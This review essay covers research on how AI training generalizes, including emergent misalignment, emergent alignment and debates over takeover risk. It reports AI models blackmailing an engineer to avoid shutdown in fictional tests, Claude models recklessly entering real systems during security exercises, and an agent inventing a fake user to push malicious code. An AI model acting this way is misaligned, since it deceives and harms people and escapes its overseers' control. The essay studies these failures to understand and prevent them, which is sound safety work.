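In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads according to distance from the training data, and that talk of an evil character explains little. They selected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance from the model's representation of each prompt to the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

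This is a prediction because the distances were available before training. It resembles Perin and Deny's finding that nearness determines whether a network recognizes a digit in a withheld pose. The figure is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a prompt, which could greatly change how harmful the answer was.

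Li and colleagues also found that format mattered. Rewriting several datasets without changing their content, such as by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Different datasets also produced different changes inside a model. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction of internal activity associated with its misalignment lowered this to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code *raised* it to 15.3%, so the two kinds of training had not simply strengthened the same "evil" feature.

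Li and colleagues' most direct argument against the character account is that models told to act evil don't show the pattern of distance. Across four such models, the correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The comparison may be unfair to the character account, because an instruction to be evil applies to every question, while training examples come with a context, and a character learned from them might appear mainly in similar contexts. Distance predicts where the misbehaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on faulty code should lead to malice rather than, say, carelessness.

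The kind of misbehaviour depends on the data too. Wang and colleagues noticed that insecure code tended to produce models that sought control or violated privacy, while bad advice produced models that gave harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues measured this more systematically, using eight models, 13 training datasets and 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues add that nobody can yet test the competing explanations against each other, because they rest on different models, data and training methods.

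### Can anyone forecast the change?

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to forecast such effects. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, they fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of the trait and measured how the other 23 traits changed. They then compared several kinds of forecast with the measured changes, using a correlation in which 1 would mean that a forecast ranked all the changes correctly.

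| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the measured changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from a description of the experiment | up to 0.35 |
| Training on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
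| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

The top row shows that the models changed in similar ways, which fits the evidence that separately trained models represent things alike. However, two of the three were versions of the same model, and all three learned from the same examples. The row is also a measurement rather than a theory, because someone has to train one model to forecast the result for another.

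The third row shows that much of the change had little to do with the trait in question. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards what it was before it had learned to be an assistant. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* likewise treats emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But it may explain why Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after fine-tuning models on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions, though the least popular answers caused more.

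The forecast from human psychology, which corresponds most closely to the character account, did better than chance but missed most of the variation. Some of its predictions were in the wrong direction. Training a model to be cooperative made it *less* agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training it to claim that it was sentient strengthened its tendency to preserve itself. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the character account is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". Marks and colleagues also leave open how complete it is.

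### Do good traits spread as well?

If narrow bad training can make a model broadly worse, narrow good training might make it broadly better. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this on a small model that would help with almost any request. They wrote four sets of principles, three based on major ethical theories and one on deference to humans, and used each to generate training answers. Some models learned from 500 examples covering many kinds of harmful request, and others from 500 about only harassment or only illegal acts. The narrowly trained models became safer in general, even on kinds of request that the researchers had removed from their training data. They also tended to endorse the matching ethical outlook. For instance, a model trained on consequentialist answers about one kind of harm agreed more with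 consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones.

The principles that worked best when training covered everything did not always carry over best from narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues use Goodman's term "projectable" for principles that carry over well, and suggest that a principle's projectability depends on how firmly the model has learned the corresponding outlook from text. This is close to Goodman's idea of entrenchment, with the model's training text in place of people's past predictions.

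*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effort at Anthropic to reduce misaligned behaviour. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests, which lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

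The next experiment used conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model is never in the difficult position itself. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies with reasons. The advice data also did better on a broader assessment. What the examples implied about the model's reasons seems to have mattered more than how close they were to the test situations, which favours the character account. If only closeness mattered, the near-copies should have done better.

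In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Marks and colleagues had recommended such stories three months earlier, based on the character account. This is the closest thing here to a successful prediction, although both groups worked at the same company, where earlier work had already used the method. For a structure-of-data explanation to predict the result, researchers would need to identify in advance which features "an AI behaves well in a story" and "an AI declines to blackmail an engineer" share. So far, they can do so only by borrowing the idea of a character.

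### Exercises that turned out to be real

Models may also have to judge whether a situation has changed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had explained the first three cases mainly as operational failures, since the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were biased towards discounting evidence that the surroundings were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 carried on even when researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs of reality, and stopped only when the evidence was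 unambiguous. The models did not try to hide their actions or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. The pattern resembles goal misgeneralization, because "complete the exercise" and "complete the exercise unless it would harm someone" lead to the same actions as long as every exercise is simulated. But Anthropic found no single cause in its training. The biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and additional training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

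## What can be forecast about the concepts and goals of advanced AI?

Anthropic worked out what had gone wrong in its security exercises only afterward. Forecasts about systems more capable than today's have to start from general premises about which concepts they will have and which of those concepts will guide their actions. Researchers who accept most of the same experimental results still make very different forecasts because they disagree about a few of these premises.

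### Can training point a system at human values?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intend it to pursue. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives a hopeful argument, which comes down to three premises:

1. A system trained to predict the world will represent human values in a simple form.
2. Later training, or engineers who locate that representation, can make it the system's goal.
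3. The goal will stay in place as AI becomes more capable.

If all three are true, advanced AI will be aligned without any great breakthrough.

The first premise applies the natural abstraction hypothesis to values. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody could locate them in it. Real networks have too little capacity for such a simulation, so they must summarize. Trees are complicated inside, yet many networks represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction of activity. Wentworth expects networks to represent "human" similarly, with values as one part of the summary, as a branching pattern is for a tree. He gives the premise a 70% chance. He later explained that this figure was for whether the things people care about are natural abstractions, and that he was less sure about human values themselves.

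The second premise is harder to defend, because training data reflect what raters approve of, which is not always what is good. Wentworth hopes the ratings are too noisy for a system to tell the difference, so that it uses the representation of values it already has. He gives this a 10–20% chance if the first premise holds. Multiplying this by his probability for the first premise gives 7–14%, and he estimates the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

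Noise in the ratings delays a system's switch from goodness to approval, but a rough calculation shows that a large dataset still causes it. Suppose that approval and goodness differ in 1% of cases, and that the system starts out favouring goodness by 1,000 to 1 because it already represents goodness. Cancelling that head start takes about 390 ratings on average if random mistakes reverse 10% of the ratings, and about 8,500 if mistakes reverse 40%.

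Engineers could avoid the ratings by finding the network's representation of values and using it directly. Wentworth thinks this is plausible, but warns that nobody knows what kind of thing to look for.

Even a system with an excellent concept of human values might not care about them. A chess player has to understand what keeps the opponent's king safe to attack it, so the two players share the concept but want opposite things. A system could likewise use a good understanding of honesty to lie convincingly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore puts little weight on models' good answers to moral questions. He argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a model can learn to answer these as it learns to answer any other question.

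AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks a model that understands human values may need little more to adopt them as goals. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge points out that developers often make a reward model, which scores a system's outputs during training, by adding one small layer to a language model. Little has to be added, then, to turn the model's knowledge of values into usable scores. Judging an outcome is also usually easier than achieving it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Finally, a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can play safe by assuming it is bad, but no equally simple rule will make it skilful.

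This is a good argument that accurate judges are easy to build. But the judge also has to control the system that acts, and Millidge accepts that a system trained hard to score well on a reward model can find that model's mistakes, especially if the system is more capable than the model.

Current models provide some support for the hopeful view. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned. Hubinger thought it was a close choice between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those a typical person would reach, and would probably pick Claude's. Hubinger was still very worried about future systems.

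### Does the world correct beliefs but not goals?

The pessimistic argument also has three premises:

1. The world corrects a system's false beliefs and bad plans almost everywhere, because they lead to failure.
2. Only people's feedback corrects its goals, and only in the situations where people give it.
3. More capable systems will act in many situations where nobody gives such feedback.

A system's abilities will therefore extend further than the goals its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, writes in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but not at goals that match the intended ones only in training. Soares compares good reasoning to a valley that many kinds of training lead into. Systems end up reasoning in much the same way wherever they enter the valley, but the valley doesn't determine what they will want.

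*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay, contrasts two faults in training data. The first teaches a model that problems with logarithms usually have answers starting with 2. When the model later uses such an answer to predict how a bridge will behave in a storm, the result makes no sense, so the model can track down the error. The second teaches a model to be nice but also to make people depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire causes no such failure, and the model can judge it only by its other desires.

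The essay adds that models can learn skills even when their training is badly designed. If engineers accidentally train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it still learns something useful. If they accidentally reward flattery, it learns to flatter. A truly well-meaning system might score worse than others in training, for instance because it wouldn't tell graders everything they wanted to hear.

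The first premise is too strong as stated. Nothing corrected Vafa and colleagues' network for failing to learn Newton's law, because it could predict orbits without it. A system gets corrected only for mistakes that interfere with what it is trying to do. A system that acts, checks the result and tries again will encounter far more such mistakes than a network that answers once, so the argument applies best to agents that work alone for long periods.

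Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reaches a related conclusion in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI will have and how closely people will supervise it. His own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

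Soares and Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving descendants, and it gave them a desire for sex. Human abilities later extended to landing on the Moon, but people did not come to want as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human abilities leapt forward for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it. Culture removed that bottleneck by letting people pass their knowledge on, and AI training has no similar bottleneck. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining a case doesn't make it irrelevant, and that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons.

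Pope's point counts against a sudden leap in ability more than against a gap between abilities and goals. Contraception would have separated sex from reproduction even if people had taken a million years to invent it. Still, evolution is a single case and differs from AI training in many ways.

In their essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers have advantages over parents and natural selection because developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, choose its data and rewards, and run as many tests as they like. They also expect a system to learn ordinary morality from text long before it can plot against anyone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites some evidence for this last point, in the form of a finding that language models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies from the first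 stage. But that resistance would preserve bad tendencies as well as good ones, and the text that models learn from includes many stories and research papers about AI behaving badly.

Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that their argument would fail if developers trained future AI very differently from today's language models. He also thinks competition could lead to a takeover even if controlling AI were technically easy.

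In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, publicly warned of something close to the pessimistic argument. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training rewards AI for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. The agent was resourceful in dealing with the maintainer but showed no comparable concern for them.

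Christiano, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models but thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. These odds also depend on how fast AI improves, how well companies protect it from theft and what governments do, so evidence about generalization bears on only part of the forecast.

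### Concepts that agree until something tests them

An intermediate argument accepts much of the hopeful one:

1. Human and AI concepts of goodness agree on ordinary cases.
2. They disagree on some unusual cases.
3. A system that optimizes hard for its own concept will find those cases.

A system could therefore seem good for years and then do something terrible because its concept of goodness rates that action highly. Suppose one option in a million is terrible but looks excellent according to the AI's concept of goodness. A test on 10,000 random options has only a 1% chance of including such an option, and a system that picks the best of ten will almost never encounter one. But a system that searches ten million options is almost certain to find one, and will choose that option because it looks so good.

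In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit worries that an AI's concept of good may be fragile. Claude 3 Opus has led some people to think that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions over to AI is more likely to end well, and retraining such a system might pull it away from goodness towards narrower aims. But if the concept is merely convergent, meaning that similar learners reach it under similar conditions, it may be as fragile as an image classifier's concept of an apple. More reinforcement learning would then be dangerous because it adds optimization pressure. Kulveit doesn't know whether the concept is natural or merely convergent.

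Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether "good" is a natural abstraction. One who was otherwise sympathetic to the idea of natural abstractions guessed that it is not. Another traced moral instincts to the evolution of intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, people of different cultures should share the idea of good, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not.

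Unlike ants, though, a language model learns from human text, and predicting what people will praise or condemn requires some idea of what they call good. Advanced models will therefore quite likely have the concept. That doesn't make it safe to optimize, because a model that predicts people well will also have learned their prejudices and the tricks that fool them.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues that an imperfect match with human concepts may be good enough. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on some inputs outside their training distribution. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty but isn't quite the same. Such an AI could still be honest wherever it matters. Its concept has to withstand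 only as much optimization as the AI applies, and an AI that merely avoids dishonest plans applies much less than one that tries to be as honest as possible. In the example above, the first AI would choose among ten options instead of ten million. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seeking power.

### When no fact settles the answer

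In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers unusual cases that, unlike those discussed so far, may have no right answer for an AI to miss. One example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who agree about familiar moral cases could extend their views to this one differently, and there may be no fact about which extension is correct. They may still care a great deal that an AI extends their values as they would, even if they can't describe how they do it.

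Carlsmith treats this part of philosophy as a form of out-of-distribution generalization. Philosophers start from confident judgments about familiar cases, look for principles that fit them, and revise both until they agree. If the right way of doing this depends on human habits of thought, learners could all discover the same physics but disagree about ethics. We also can't check the answers, such as a judgment about the pigs, against observations as we can check a weather forecast.

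The distinction between having a concept and caring about it applies here too. Carlsmith expects a highly capable AI to know how people would extend their concepts, and thinks the main difficulty is getting it to extend them the same way.

Many of the worst actions an AI could take, such as killing everyone or escaping its developers' control, can be recognized as wrong without subtle philosophy. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building systems that reliably avoid these actions, then using their help with subtler cases. Manipulation is a subtler case that may need to be addressed before relying on that help, because an AI that helps with research will have many chances to influence the researchers, perhaps in ways too complicated for them to follow. The line between persuasion and manipulation is also hard to draw, even among people.

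### Do values have a structure that a learner could use?

If human values had a structure like that of images or language, a learner could extend them from fewer examples. Impartiality between persons is the most promising candidate for a symmetry. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ measure how well the lives of $n$ people go, and let $W$ be the overall value of the outcome. Impartiality requires that

$$W(u_1, \dots, u_n) = W(u_{\pi(1)}, \dots, u_{\pi(n)})$$

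for every reordering $\pi$. If Anna does well and Maria badly, the outcome is exactly as good as it would be with their places exchanged.

If this symmetry is correct, one judgment about ten people whose lives all go differently covers all 10!, or about 3.6 million, arrangements of those people. Developers could also catch some errors without knowing the right answer, because a system that changes its verdict when two people trade places must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. A system that applied the symmetry everywhere would count strangers as much as the people in its training examples.

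But impartiality leaves most moral questions open. In one outcome, two people's lives might have values of 9 and 1, and in another, both might have a value of 4. A rule that maximizes the total ranks the first outcome higher, and a rule that protects the worst-off person ranks the second higher, yet both rules are impartial. Like the symmetry of an invariant network, impartiality ensures consistency but not correctness. It also doesn't determine who counts as a person, so it can't settle the case of the pigs.

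Some people reject the symmetry, most often because of special obligations. Many think a parent at the scene of an accident should save their own child first. This view is also symmetric if relationships are swapped along with the people. The rule "every parent should put their own child first" applies equally to all parents, much as the laws of physics are the same in every direction if gravity is rotated along with the table. The dispute is therefore about whether moral judgments should depend on relationships. If they should, a strictly impartial AI will treat different cases as the same, like a network that can't tell a 6 from a 9. Otherwise, ordinary human favouritism is a mistake that an AI trained on people's judgments will learn.

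Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that undermines them. A preference for one's relatives is an obvious candidate, and debunking it could favour the impartial side. But if moral instincts in general come from cooperation among unrelated primates, then fairness to strangers also has an evolutionary origin, and we need some reason besides origin to trust one over the other.

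Locality and compositional structure are also doubtful assumptions about morality. If the value of an outcome were a sum over separate lives, a learner could judge each life alone and add up the results, as with the café's prices. People who think inequality is bad in itself reject this, because inequality is a relation between lives. Moral judgments can also depend on distant events, such as a promise made ten years ago that makes an otherwise harmless act wrong. Pleasure usually makes a situation better, but one person's pleasure at another's pain arguably makes it worse. This is closer to multiplying a positive number by a negative one than to adding them, so a learner biased towards sums would get it wrong.

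### What forecasters can check before deployment

Without settling these disputes, forecasters can look for places where a system's training leaves its behaviour open, starting with which combinations of features the training data cover. Suppose a developer describes situations by six features, such as who gave the instructions and whether the action can be undone, with four options for each. There are 4,096 combinations, too many to examine closely, but only 240 pairs of options from different features. Each example contains 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen examples can cover every pair. Missing pairs matter because a learner like Lippl and Stachenfeld's can't use an interaction between parts it has never seen together. A missing pair, like the gap in Anthropic's security exercises, shows where a failure is possible but not what form it will take.

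Forecasters can also change a situation and check whether the system responds as it should. Its behavior should usually stay the same if they change people's names, the language or the format, but it should often change if they remove someone's consent. The change from a test to reality is the most important and the hardest to imitate. *AGI Ruin* argues that a system may first get a real opportunity to overpower its operators when it is already dangerous, so no earlier test could include one. A system that recognizes a test could also behave well only until the test ends.

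Finally, forecasters can compare several models on cases unlike their training data. If models that agree on ordinary moral questions disagree on unusual ones, their training hasn't determined the answer, and a developer should not assume that the next model will get it right. Agreement is harder to interpret because models can share a failing, as the models of molecules did on unfamiliar inputs. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed training one learner on another's answers and checking whether the two generalize in the same way. Researchers could try this with people as the first learner by training a model only on human verdicts about ordinary cases, then asking both the people and the model about cases that neither had considered.
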